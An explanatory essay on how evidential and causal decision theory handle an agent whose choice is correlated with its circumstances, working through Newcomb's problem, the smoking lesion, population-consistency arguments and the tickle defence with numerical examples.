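# Whether a decision theory can be applied to an agent whose decision is already correlated with its circumstances

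## What a decision theory is given, and how choice and correlation come into conflict

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. In most versions, the agent lists the available acts and the ways the world might be, rates how good each combination would be, and chooses the act that does best on average. Taking the average requires probabilities, and some theories also require facts about what causes what. These probabilities and causal facts make up the input model.

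A conflict arises when the model given to a decision theory describes the agent as well as its surroundings. The agent may know that people with a certain gene tend to choose one way, or that a highly reliable predictor has already predicted its choice. Its choice then looks like another fact to infer from the evidence, but the decision theory still treats it as something for the agent to decide.

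### Acts, states and expected utility

An act is what the agent chooses, and a state is a feature of the world that the act does not cause. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* (Titelbaum 2022) illustrates both with an umbrella example. The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how much the agent values each outcome.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it | −10 | 0 |

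Suppose the agent gives rain a probability of 0.30. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0 × 0.30 + (−1) × 0.70 = −0.7, and leaving it has an expected utility of −10 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.70 = −3. So the agent should take the umbrella, even though it probably won't rain, because getting soaked is much worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing.

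Both sums use the same 0.30, which is harmless here because carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather. The statistician Leonard Savage built this assumption into the theory he published in 1954, which weights each outcome by the unconditional probability of the state, P(S), whichever act is being evaluated.

Suppose a student reasons that studying for his exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. Titelbaum gives him utilities of 18 for studying and passing, 20 for passing without studying, −5 for studying and failing, and −3 for failing without studying. Not studying is better by 2 whether he passes or fails, so it dominates studying, and Savage's formula always favours a dominant act. The student's argument fails because studying makes him more likely to pass. Savage knew about such cases and required acts and states to be independent of each other, so on his approach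 the student has to redraw the table using states that don't depend on whether he studies.

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead changed the formula, weighting each outcome by P(S | A), the probability of the state given the act. If the student thinks he has a 0.8 chance of passing when he studies and 0.3 when he doesn't, studying has an expected value of 18 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = 13.4. Not studying has an expected value of 20 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = 3.9, so he should study.

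This repair changes what the input model contains. In Savage's model, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, and only states have probabilities, so "I take the umbrella" has no probability. Jeffrey's model treats that sentence as a proposition like any other. Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* describes the agent's choices as "blended with states of nature in a single space" and takes the value of an act to be the utility the agent expects on the supposition that the act's proposition is true. That expectation uses conditional probabilities, P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), so the agent needs a nonzero probability for the act, P(A).

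Jeffrey's model therefore allows for evidence about one's own choice, while Savage's does not. The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this in Jeffrey's favour, arguing that an agent is part of the world and should be able to have beliefs about itself. It adds that an agent can adopt Jeffrey's model, with its single space of propositions, without adopting his rule for ranking acts.

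### Conditioning and intervening

Two rules dominate the literature. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write them in a common notation, where U is utility, A is the decision and a is a particular act. Leaving out anything the agent has already observed, they are:

- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the a that maximises E[U | A = a].
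- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the a that maximises E[U | do(A = a)].

EDT is Jeffrey's original rule. The agent conditions on the act, updating all its beliefs as if it had just learned that it does a. The "do" in the CDT formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention, which sets the act from outside and cuts its links to its causes. Some other versions of CDT use conditionals of the form "if the agent were to do a, then S would hold". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the versions give equivalent advice whenever a case meets their background assumptions.

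A health example shows the difference. Suppose that people who take a certain supplement get a certain disease less often. The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* considers one possible explanation: people who worry about their health both take the supplement and exercise more, and the exercise is what protects them. Concern for health is then a common cause of the other two, and the graph has three variables:

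supplement (A) ← concern for health (C) → disease (D)

No arrow runs from A to D. In an illustrative population, half the people have the concern. Of those with the concern, 80% take the supplement and 10% get the disease. Of those without it, 20% take the supplement and 30% get the disease.

Nora does not know which half she belongs to. If she conditions on taking the supplement, her probability of being a health-concerned person rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and her probability of disease becomes 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. If she conditions on not taking it, the same calculation gives 0.26. An intervention instead replaces the link from C to A with a stipulated act and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The probability of C therefore stays at 0.5, and the probability of disease is 0.20 whether or not she takes the supplement, which is also what a researcher would find by handing out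 the pills at random.

Suppose the disease costs Nora 100 units of utility and the pill tastes bad enough to cost her 1.

| | Take it | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | −15 | −26 |
| CDT | −21 | −20 |

Nobody in the story thinks the pill does any good. She should still swallow it according to EDT's formula, but not according to CDT's.

The disagreement disappears if Nora learns whether C holds. Among people with the concern, the rate of disease is 10% whether or not they take the supplement, so once she knows that she has the concern, her choice is no further evidence about the disease. That is, P(D | A and C) = P(D | C), so C screens off the correlation. Both formulas then give −11 for taking the supplement and −10 for leaving it. If she learns that she lacks the concern, both give −31 for taking it and −30 for leaving it.

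MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can estimate the numbers EDT needs by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they do and how they fare. For CDT's numbers, the agent needs something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns acts to "sufficiently similar agents to ourselves". Both methods rely on agents similar to the one deciding, but Nora's survey covered the whole population.

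### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case with this structure is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and has left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and is 99% confident that the prediction is correct whichever choice it makes.

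| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let each dollar be worth one unit of utility. EDT's sums are then:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

An agent who follows EDT takes one box. CDT gives the prediction the same probability in both rows, because the choice cannot affect a prediction that has already been made. If p is the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, then taking one box is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both is worth $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000p + $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, since that is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

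The 99% makes the story vivid, but the disagreement does not depend on it. With these prizes EDT favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, and Jeffrey himself called the high correlation a red herring. What the case needs is a common cause: some disposition or brain state from which the predictor works and from which the choice later follows. (Functional decision theory, or FDT, asks a different question again: which output of the agent's decision procedure would be best, given that the predictor may have modelled that same procedure?)

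### Two assumptions that collide

Both theories, when an agent applies them to Nora's pill or Newcomb's boxes, rely on two assumptions:

1. Each act is open to the agent.
2. The input model already links the act to the agent's circumstances.

Each seems harmless alone. The first is needed for there to be anything to advise on, and the second for Nora's choice to be evidence about her health. But the model that supplies the correlation also implies a probability for the choice. Before Nora has thought about it at all, her numbers imply that she takes the supplement with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Jeffrey observes that someone who is making a decision regards the probabilities of her options "as inputs, driving the mechanism, not driven by it." In Nora's graph, however, the arrow points into her act, so the mechanism drives those probabilities.

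The conflict is clearest when the correlation is perfect. Suppose that everyone with the concern takes the supplement, that nobody else does, and that Nora knows she has the concern. The probability that she doesn't take it is then zero. EDT's formula would require dividing by that zero, so the value of not taking the supplement is undefined, even though it is supposedly one of her options. CDT's formula still gives a number, because an intervention overrides the link between the concern and the supplement. But that number is the value of an act produced by something other than the causes that, according to the model, determine what she does.

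Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the quarrel between the two theories comes down to whether the agent conditions on an event or on an action to bring the event about. Hitchcock extended their approach in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016). *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* objects that a real choice need not be an intervention in the technical sense, which requires some influence on the act that is independent of the act's other causes in the model. Suppose that an agent's disposition fully determines whether it takes one box, and that the predictor errs only because it reads the disposition imperfectly. Then no such independent influence exists, yet the agent may still weigh the boxes and choose. The objection seems right, so writing "do" in a formula does not by itself establish that the act is open.

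People arguing about these cases often confuse three questions that need separate answers. One is whether the case is consistent, meaning that a single agent could fit the whole description. A description may state that an agent always follows a certain theory and also that a gene makes the agent more or less likely to do what the theory forbids. Critics suspect that the smoking lesion case, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, contains this kind of contradiction.

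Another question is whether the case involves a decision. A causal graph can include a sneeze as well as a choice, so a consistent description may still describe something that merely happens to the agent. Jeffrey came to believe that Newcomb's problem is not a decision problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Joyce maintains that it is.

The remaining question is which theory answers the case correctly. The forum post *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* stresses that the two sides can accept exactly the same model and still disagree, because they differ over what the agent should suppose when it compares acts. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Titelbaum cites, 31.4% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 21.3% towards one-boxing, with the rest undecided or giving some other answer. Answering one question does not settle the others.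 For example, showing that a supposed counterexample to EDT is inconsistent removes an objection to EDT but gives no reason to think EDT is true.

The main response to the conflict is to require that the input model describe the agent's own decision procedure, the whole process by which the agent's beliefs and desires produce an act, rather than how people in general behave. Nora may use the survey's 80% and 20% only if concern for health would sway her own choice to that degree. This is doubtful if the people surveyed bought their pills on a whim and she is calculating expected utilities.

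## The smoking lesion and the agent who follows a fixed theory

In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT usually leave with more money than people who follow CDT. Opponents of EDT have therefore looked for a case where following EDT is plainly a mistake. The most discussed candidate is the smoking lesion, which has the same structure as Nora's supplement, with a lesion in place of concern for health.

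The case may seem inconsistent because the correlation comes from people who choose in different ways, while the argument against EDT applies that correlation to an agent who always chooses as EDT recommends.

### The case and its numbers

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) attributes the case to the philosopher Brian Skyrms and supplies figures for it. In its imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers because an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer. Susan is deciding whether to smoke and cannot check whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at 1,000 units of utility and not dying of the cancer at 1,000,000.

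The story leaves open how strongly smoking indicates the lesion. Suppose that half the population has it, including 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, so that P(lesion | smoke) = 0.8 and P(lesion | refrain) = 0.2. If Susan conditions on her act, her chances of survival are:

- Smoke: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.206.
- Refrain: 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.794.

Smoking is then worth 206,000 + 1,000 = 207,000 and refraining is worth 794,000, so EDT recommends refraining.

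CDT leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.5 whichever act Susan considers. Her chance of survival is therefore 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5 either way. Smoking is worth 501,000 and refraining 500,000, so CDT recommends smoking. A different base rate for the lesion would change both totals by the same amount and leave smoking ahead by 1,000.

Hardly anyone thinks Susan should give up smoking, which she enjoys and which does her no harm. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) reports knowing of nobody who denies that she should smoke.

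Weakening the correlation does little to help EDT. The lesion lowers Susan's chance of survival by 0.98, a loss she values at 980,000. EDT therefore recommends refraining whenever P(lesion | smoke) exceeds P(lesion | refrain) by more than 1,000/980,000, or about 0.001. To reverse the recommendation, a defender of EDT has to show that Susan's smoking would be practically no evidence of the lesion.

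### Why the numbers cannot describe a population of EDT agents

The defender can start from the fact that EDT is a fixed rule. Given the same probabilities and the same utilities, it always recommends the same act, unless two acts tie. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that everyone in the population applies EDT to the same beliefs and desires, and does what it recommends.
2. Then everyone does the same thing, whether or not they have the lesion.
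3. So the proportion of smokers is the same among people with the lesion as among people without it. Either everyone in both groups smokes or nobody does.
4. The figures above imply something else, namely that 80% of people with the lesion smoke and only 20% of people without it. So they cannot describe this population.
5. If Susan belongs to this population and knows how its members choose, she cannot use those figures for her own choice.

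This argument is common in online forums, often as a puzzle about a country in which everyone follows EDT. If EDT tells them all to refrain, nobody there smokes, so the lesion can't be common among smokers. The forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls the case ill-posed for this reason. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept the argument, although they use the case to illustrate their own theory. They concede that the probability distribution they gave their EDT agent "lies to her" and recommend that philosophers abandon the case. Sjölander (2026) makes the same point formally in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*: unless the lesion affects people's theories or beliefs, it can influence smoking only if some agents follow neither EDT nor CDT.

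Suppose, then, that Susan corrects her input model. She knows that people like her choose in the same way with or without the lesion, so she uses the base rate of 0.5 in both rows:

- Smoke: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 501,000.
- Refrain: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000.

EDT now recommends smoking. Susan gets the same numbers as CDT by conditioning on her act, without any intervention, because the act is no evidence about the lesion.

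If everyone in the population smokes, the frequency of the lesion among non-smokers is undefined. But while Susan is still working out her answer, she does not know what she will do, so she can give each act a nonzero probability. She is uncertain about the result of a calculation, and that result is the same whatever the state of her arteries. This is a reason to use the base rate in both rows.

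The corrected model is also stable, unlike the original. If everyone starts with 0.8 and 0.2, everyone refrains, and the correlation that led them to refrain does not exist. If everyone starts with 0.5 and 0.5, everyone smokes, and smoking is still uncorrelated with the lesion.

The argument depends on everyone having the same inputs, using the same procedure, and acting as it recommends. Someone who wants to restore the correlation can drop any of these assumptions, but must then ask whether Susan's own decision would indicate the lesion, since a correlation among other people is not enough to show that it would.

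### A lesion that changes the inputs

People who follow the same theory can act differently if they want different things. Yudkowsky and Soares formalise the smoking lesion case with two utility functions. An agent with the lesion gains 1,000 from smoking, and an agent without it loses 1. Smoking can therefore correlate with the lesion even if everyone follows the same theory.

Susan need not learn anything from her decision. If she knows that she loves smoking and that only people with the lesion do, she already knows that she has it. Her chance of survival is then 0.01 whichever act she chooses, so smoking is worth 11,000 and refraining 10,000, and EDT recommends smoking. The tickle defence of EDT develops this point about introspection. Susan can learn about the lesion from her act only if she is unaware of her own desires while she acts on them, which Yudkowsky and Soares agree is contrived.

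*Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes robots for which this kind of ignorance at least makes sense. A factory has produced equal numbers of two types. Smoke-lovers gain 10 units of utility from smoking, while the other robots lose 1 because cigarettes cost something. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Every robot counts its own destruction as a loss of 100.

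Each robot has one component that stores its beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with its utility function to choose an act. The first component has no access to the second. A smoke-lover therefore uses the value of 10 in its calculations without believing that it is a smoke-lover. The robots also act at random on rare occasions, so neither act ever has a probability of zero.

Suppose these robots follow EDT. If all the smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence of being one. A smoke-lover would then expect about −90 from smoking and about 0 from refraining, so it would refrain. If instead the smoke-lovers smoked only by accident, like the others, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover would then expect −40 from smoking and −50 from refraining, so it would smoke.

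The population can settle only between these extremes. A commenter on the post derived the balance point and checked it with a simulation. With equal numbers of the two types, smoke-lovers end up smoking one and a half times as often as the other robots, which still smoke only by accident. A robot that smokes then has a 0.6 probability of being a smoke-lover, compared with about 0.5 for a robot that refrains. Both acts are worth −50 to a smoke-lover, so it has no reason to change. Under CDT, smoke-lovers would smoke, because −40 is better than −50.

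Here a robot's own act indicates whether it is doomed, and the smoke-lovers miss out on a harmless pleasure by following EDT. But the correlation is much weaker than in Susan's story, and it settles at the level where the bad news exactly offsets the pleasure of smoking. With Susan's utilities, the same reasoning would produce a gap of about 0.001 between P(lesion | smoke) and P(lesion | refrain), compared with 0.6 in the original figures.

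The example also depends on a strange design, as the post admits. Another commenter objects that a smoke-lover in this story considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, but values that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. The commenter constructs a case in which the same mismatch makes CDT agents do worse. Smoke-lovers gain 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy them and lose 90 if he is not, and the other robots always lose by smoking. The hunter destroys every smoke-lover, so each of them would gain 10 by smoking. A smoke-lover that follows CDT and gives itself an even chance of being one calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it refrains. One that follows EDT treats smoking as a sign that it is a smoke-lover, so it smokes.

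Another reply in the discussion argues that CDT's caution is correct given what the robot believes. Either way, the robots are weak evidence against EDT, because they have no access to a fact that already guides their calculations and because the payoffs can be chosen to make either theory look bad.

### A lesion that overrides the decision

The lesion might instead act after the decision procedure has finished. Everyone follows EDT and reaches the same decision, but some people then act against it, and the lesion makes this more likely. This is also a natural way to describe real people, who follow any theory imperfectly. Someone can be convinced by the case for not smoking and still light a cigarette ten minutes later.

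Suppose that everyone decides to refrain, and that 2% of people with the lesion smoke anyway, along with 0.5% of people without it. Half the population has the lesion, as before. Then:

- P(lesion | smoke) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8.
- P(lesion | refrain) = 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.995) ≈ 0.496.

Hardly anyone smokes, but smoking is still as strong a sign of the lesion as in the original story, because P(lesion | smoke) depends on the ratio of the two lapse rates rather than their size. If Susan conditions on the physical act, smoking is worth 207,000 and refraining about 503,700, so EDT recommends refraining. This population matches the description of the case, unlike the one in which nobody could smoke.

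However, the people who smoke in this population are people who decided not to. Susan is working out what to decide, and her decision comes from a procedure that gives the same result with or without the lesion. The probability of the lesion given that she *decides* to smoke is therefore 0.5, as it is given that she decides to refrain. Suppose that anyone who decides to smoke does so. The values are then:

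- Decide to smoke: 500,000 + 1,000 = 501,000.
- Decide to refrain: 500,000 + 0.0125 × 1,000 ≈ 500,013.

The last term appears because 1.25% of the people who decide to refrain end up smoking and enjoying it. EDT recommends deciding to smoke.

So the answer depends on what the variable for the act stands for. According to *Impartiality and causal decision theory* (1988), a published defence of EDT distinguishes an agent's choice from what she then does. It holds that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that she knows this, but that her choices need not fully determine what she does. If Susan decides not to smoke and later finds a cigarette in her hand, she has reason to worry, but she may still have no reason to worry about a decision to smoke.

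A critic can insist that EDT, as usually stated, conditions on the act and not on the decision. But in this version of the story Susan only partly controls the act, and all the information about the lesion comes from the part she does not control. Treating the act as her option would include a lapse that she does not choose. A better objection would suppose that the lesion interferes with her reasoning itself, so that people with the lesion and people without it reach different decisions from the same beliefs and desires. In that case they do not all follow the same procedure.

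### A population that mixes procedures

In forum discussions, some people answer the consistency argument by reading "people who smoke" as "people whose decision theory tells them to smoke". The lesion might make people more likely to accept such a theory. Here is a population of 1,000 that fits the original figures exactly:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Follow CDT and smoke | 400 | 100 |
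| Follow EDT and refrain | 100 | 400 |

Of the 500 smokers, 400 have the lesion, and of the 500 who refrain, 100 do. So P(lesion | smoke) = 0.8 and P(lesion | refrain) = 0.2, even though everyone follows a respectable theory exactly.

Now suppose Susan knows she follows EDT. Of the 500 people who do, 100 have the lesion, so she starts with a probability of 0.2 that she has it. Her act gives her no further evidence, because everyone who follows EDT makes the same choice whether or not they have the lesion. She should therefore use 0.2 in both rows, which gives a survival chance of 0.794 for either act. Refraining is worth 794,000 and smoking 795,000, so she smokes.

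This is awkward for the table as well as for the critic of EDT. Every other EDT agent who knows which theory she follows will reason in the same way, and smoke. The bottom row is then false, and with all 1,000 people smoking, the correlation has gone again. One could keep it by replacing the EDT agents in the bottom row with people who follow a simple rule such as "never smoke". But Susan does not follow that rule, and their low rate of cancer tells her nothing about what her own smoking would indicate. (Whether people like these belong in her reference class at all is a wider question about statistical evidence.)

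The table is consistent, however, if the agents do not know which theory they follow. Susan then has only the population figures to go on. She obtains 0.8 conditional on smoking and 0.2 conditional on refraining, so she refrains. The other EDT agents do likewise, so their behaviour matches the table. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise hold that the EDT agent's beliefs would be accurate only if she lived, without knowing it, among agents who use a different procedure.

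Such ignorance seems odd in someone who has just done EDT's calculations, since doing them is good evidence that she follows EDT. It is less odd in a human being, who may do the calculations and still wonder whether she will act on them. Even slight doubt can make EDT recommend refraining. If Susan thinks there is a small chance that she will choose in some other way that the lesion influences, then smoking would be evidence that she had chosen in that way. The consistency argument is therefore strongest for an agent who is certain of her own procedure, and it weakens quickly as she becomes less certain.

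Neal gives the most developed version of the case in which a lesion influences people's choice of theory. In his story everyone wants to smoke but wants much more to avoid cancer. At first they all believe, mistakenly, that smoking and cancer are correlated without either causing the other. Some smoke and some refrain. Researchers later find a real correlation, and a randomized trial shows that smoking does not cause cancer. Interviews reveal no difference between smokers and non-smokers in their beliefs about smoking or their desire to smoke. The remaining explanation is that something affects both people's risk of cancer and the decision rule they use, perhaps unconsciously. Neal calls the story "rather implausible" but not much more so than the usual one.

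Two philosophers whom Neal quotes had denied that the lesion could work this way. Arif Ahmed argued in 2014 that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation. Those people would make the same choice under EDT and CDT, so the lesion cannot promote smoking by making people adopt one theory over the other. Neal accepts this for Ahmed's version of the case, but replies that one can equally well imagine a world in which everybody knows about the correlation.

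Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that rational agents with the same probabilities and desires will reach the same decision, so a common cause cannot affect which rule they use. This is close to the first two steps of the consistency argument. Neal replies that Eells's argument requires everyone to have found the correct decision theory, not just to be trying to be rational. The history of Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can be wrong about decision theory for decades.

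This is a good reply to Eells because it shows that sincere reasoners with the same beliefs and desires could still differ in a way that correlates with a lesion, so the description of the population is not contradictory. Neal thinks that EDT would then seem to advise Susan not to smoke, and that she should smoke anyway. He compares her to someone who notices that the people she regards as rational get cancer more often than the people she regards as irrational. Such a person would hardly expect to protect herself by doing something she regards as irrational, and she probably could not coherently try.

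What we can learn about EDT from Neal's story depends on whether Susan has settled on a theory. If she is still deciding between EDT and CDT, smoking would reveal which she chose, and that would be evidence of the lesion. But then she does not yet follow EDT. If she has settled on EDT and knows it, her probability for the lesion is already 0.2 and smoking will not raise it. The traditional objection requires an agent who reliably does what EDT recommends but whose choice still reveals whether she is that sort of agent. No one fits that description without the ignorance described above.

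### Stipulating what the agent believes

A defender of the original case may feel that this attention to populations misses the point of a thought experiment. Smoking is stipulated to be evidence of cancer, and anyone who changes the probabilities is discussing a different case. The forum thread *On the Smoking Lesion, P(Cancer|Smoking) != P(Cancer), by hypothesis* makes this reply in its title. One contributor adds that the only available acts are smoking and not smoking. Refraining to avoid cancer is not a separate option from refraining for some other reason, so on this view Susan's motives don't affect what EDT recommends. Another answers that Susan can observe her preferences and treat them like any other evidence.

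An author can stipulate that Susan has inconsistent beliefs, as people often do. She might be sure that she follows EDT and that everyone who follows EDT chooses alike, yet still be convinced that her smoking would indicate the lesion. Given that conviction, she should refrain according to EDT.

This establishes less than the critic of EDT wanted. If Susan's belief is false, or she has no good grounds for it, her mistake may lie in the belief and not in how she acts on it. Yudkowsky and Soares test agents only with accurate models for a similar reason. If an agent were given a model in which she was playing draughts when the game was really chess, her moves would reveal little about her skill at making decisions. A critic who wants to blame EDT itself needs a Susan whose beliefs are accurate, and so must explain how the lesion influences the decisions of people like her. This brings back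 the questions about inputs, overrides and mixed procedures.

The critic is still right that a decision theory is supposed to advise people as they are, including people with bad models, and that CDT advises Susan well even if she believes the original figures.

### Why CDT gives the same advice with either model

CDT's good advice can make the original figures look sounder than they are. If everyone follows CDT with the same beliefs and desires, then everyone smokes, with or without the lesion. A correlation between smoking and the lesion is just as impossible in this population as it was among the EDT agents. The 0.8 and 0.2 are wrong here too, but the error has no effect on the recommendation:

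| Probability of the lesion in the input model | EDT: smoke / refrain | CDT: smoke / refrain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 if she smokes, 0.2 if she refrains | 207,000 / 794,000 | 501,000 / 500,000 |
| 0.5 whichever she does | 501,000 / 500,000 | 501,000 / 500,000 |

CDT's totals stay the same because its intervention removes the arrow from the lesion to the act, and with it all the model's information about how the lesion influences smoking. This leaves only the base rate of the lesion, which is the same for both acts, and the 1,000 that smoking is worth. Replacing the 80% and 20% with any other figures, even impossible ones, would not change CDT's totals as long as the base rate stayed the same.

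EDT uses the figures that CDT discards, so a mistake in them leads EDT to give bad advice. The fault is then in the model, though it is easy to blame EDT.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* offers a charitable account of CDT. An ideal agent could condition on every input to its decision, which would screen off the correlation between its act and the lesion, so EDT and CDT would agree. Real agents often cannot observe all their inputs, and CDT makes up for this by cutting the links that conditioning on those inputs would have screened off. On this account, the intervention substitutes for self-knowledge, and it works well in Susan's case. But CDT cuts every arrow into the act, so it would also remove a link that belongs in an accurate model of the agent, such as one to a predictor who has worked out what her decision procedure will recommend.

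## The lesion that works through desire, and the tickle defence

In the early 1980s Eells gave a general defence of EDT, based on the idea that an agent's self-knowledge can take the place of CDT's intervention. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the urge a smoker with the lesion might feel before lighting a cigarette.

The urge need not be a bodily feeling. According to Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells held that a sophisticated agent always has a "metatickle", which is a proposition about her own beliefs and desires. Applied to Susan, the defence has four premises and a conclusion:

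1. The lesion influences whether Susan smokes only by influencing her beliefs and desires, from which she works out which act is best.
2. Susan believes this about the lesion.
3. By the time she chooses, she knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. EDT conditions on everything she knows, including those beliefs and desires.
5. So her act gives her no further information about the lesion, and EDT recommends smoking, which she enjoys.

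The argument is that P(lesion | smoke and T) = P(lesion | refrain and T), where T is what Susan knows about her beliefs and desires. In other words, T screens off the act from the lesion.

### How a craving screens off the act

In a hypothetical group of 1,600 people, half have the lesion. The lesion gives 90% of them a craving for cigarettes, and 10% of the others also have the craving. Of the people with the craving, 87.5% smoke, compared with 12.5% of those without it. Those who have the craving but don't smoke, or who smoke without having it, have reasons unrelated to the lesion, such as the price or the company they keep.

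| | Lesion | No lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 630 | 70 | 0.9 |
| Craving, refrains | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| No craving, smokes | 10 | 90 | 0.1 |
| No craving, refrains | 70 | 630 | 0.1 |

Altogether, 640 of the 800 smokers have the lesion, and so do 160 of the 800 people who refrain. These proportions match the 0.8 and 0.2 in the original story.

Suppose Susan notices that she has the craving. This is bad news, since it raises her probability of having the lesion from 0.5 to 0.9. But the probability is 0.9 whether she smokes or refrains. Her chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108 in both cases. Smoking is therefore worth 109,000 and refraining 108,000, so she should smoke according to EDT.

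Everyone counted in this table could be following EDT. The consistency argument ruled out a correlation among EDT agents who share the same beliefs and desires, but these people want different things and know what they want. Someone with the craving refrains if her other reasons outweigh it, and someone without it may smoke to be sociable. So the figures 0.8 and 0.2 can be accurate for a population of EDT agents even though none of them should use those figures when deciding whether to smoke.

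The forum post *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, which favours evidential reasoning, objects that the tickle defence does not apply to the standard medical case and yields only trivial conclusions where it does apply. The first complaint is fair if the story stipulates that the lesion bypasses desire, since that contradicts the first premise. The second seems too harsh. The recommendation to smoke does follow in one line once T screens off the lesion, but it is not obvious that a strong correlation across a whole population can be useless to every self-aware member of it.

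The defence is also awkward for people who like EDT because EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Another forum post, *Did EDT get it right all along?*, describes a case by Caspar Oesterheld called the Two-Boxing Gene, in which the predictor looks only at a gene correlated with people's choices in Newcomb's problem and doesn't simulate their reasoning. This gives Newcomb's problem the medical structure of the smoking lesion, and the post treats the case as an attempt to make one-boxing look right even with that structure.

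If the gene works through an agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, the tickle defence applies to her as it does to Susan, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. The post accepts that observing one's own utility function removes the act's "evidential power", but recommends using that power while one is still ignorant of it. The tickle defence therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, so anyone who thinks Susan should smoke but the carrier of the gene should take one box needs to identify some other difference between them.

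### Deliberation that changes what the agent knows

The third premise leaves open whether Susan has to know the beliefs and desires she starts with or the ones she has after deliberating. Jeffrey, who gave a version of the same defence, thought that only the final ones count, because she acts on those.

Skyrms described a loop through which deliberation can change an agent's probabilities and expectations. An agent in Newcomb's problem starts with some probability that she will take both boxes, though philosophers dispute whether she can have such a probability while she deliberates. That probability is evidence about the prediction, so it affects how much she expects from each act. Her expectations then make her more or less likely to take both boxes, and the loop repeats.

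Let g be P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes). Under EDT, taking one box is worth 1,000,000g − 1,000 more than taking both, so it is the better choice whenever g is above 0.001.

Skyrms's model assumes that the agent grows more confident that she will do whichever act currently looks better. It also assumes that g shrinks towards zero as she approaches certainty about either act, because by then she has learned nearly everything about herself that she could learn from the act.

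Let x be her probability of taking both boxes, and suppose for illustration that g = 3.2x(1 − x). If she starts at x = 0.5, then g is 0.8 and taking one box leads by 799,000. She leans towards one box, so x falls, and g falls with it. When x reaches about 0.0003, g is down to 0.001, the two acts tie, and she stops. If something pushed x lower, taking both boxes would look better and she would drift back.

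So she ends up about 99.97% sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She settles on both boxes only if she starts out almost certain that she will take them. CDT rules out taking one box from any starting point, so on this model self-examination does not make the two theories agree.

Eells replied in 1984 by giving the agent a sense of urgency, which makes her avoid indecision as the time to choose gets closer. Huttegger objects that this adds something EDT does not contain. How much an agent dislikes indecision would become part of the theory, and even then it is unclear that urgency would push her towards taking two boxes rather than one.

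Huttegger keeps Skyrms's first assumption and changes the second. In Skyrms's model, g closes only as the agent becomes certain of an act, whereas in Huttegger's it closes because the agent is learning about her own attitudes, whatever she currently expects to do. The two conditional probabilities move towards each other while they differ, and once they are equal they stay equal.

This makes the stopping point unstable. The agent may still lean towards one box at first. When g reaches 0.001 the acts tie, but she goes on examining her attitudes, since her act and the prediction are still correlated and there may be more to learn. At g = 0.0005 taking both boxes is better by 500, so she now leans towards that. Huttegger shows that under these conditions deliberation generally ends in certainty that she will take both boxes, wherever it started. In the simplest version she also ends up with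 even odds on the million, but only because that version assumes that the two conditional probabilities always add up to one. The result doesn't hold when they can vary separately.

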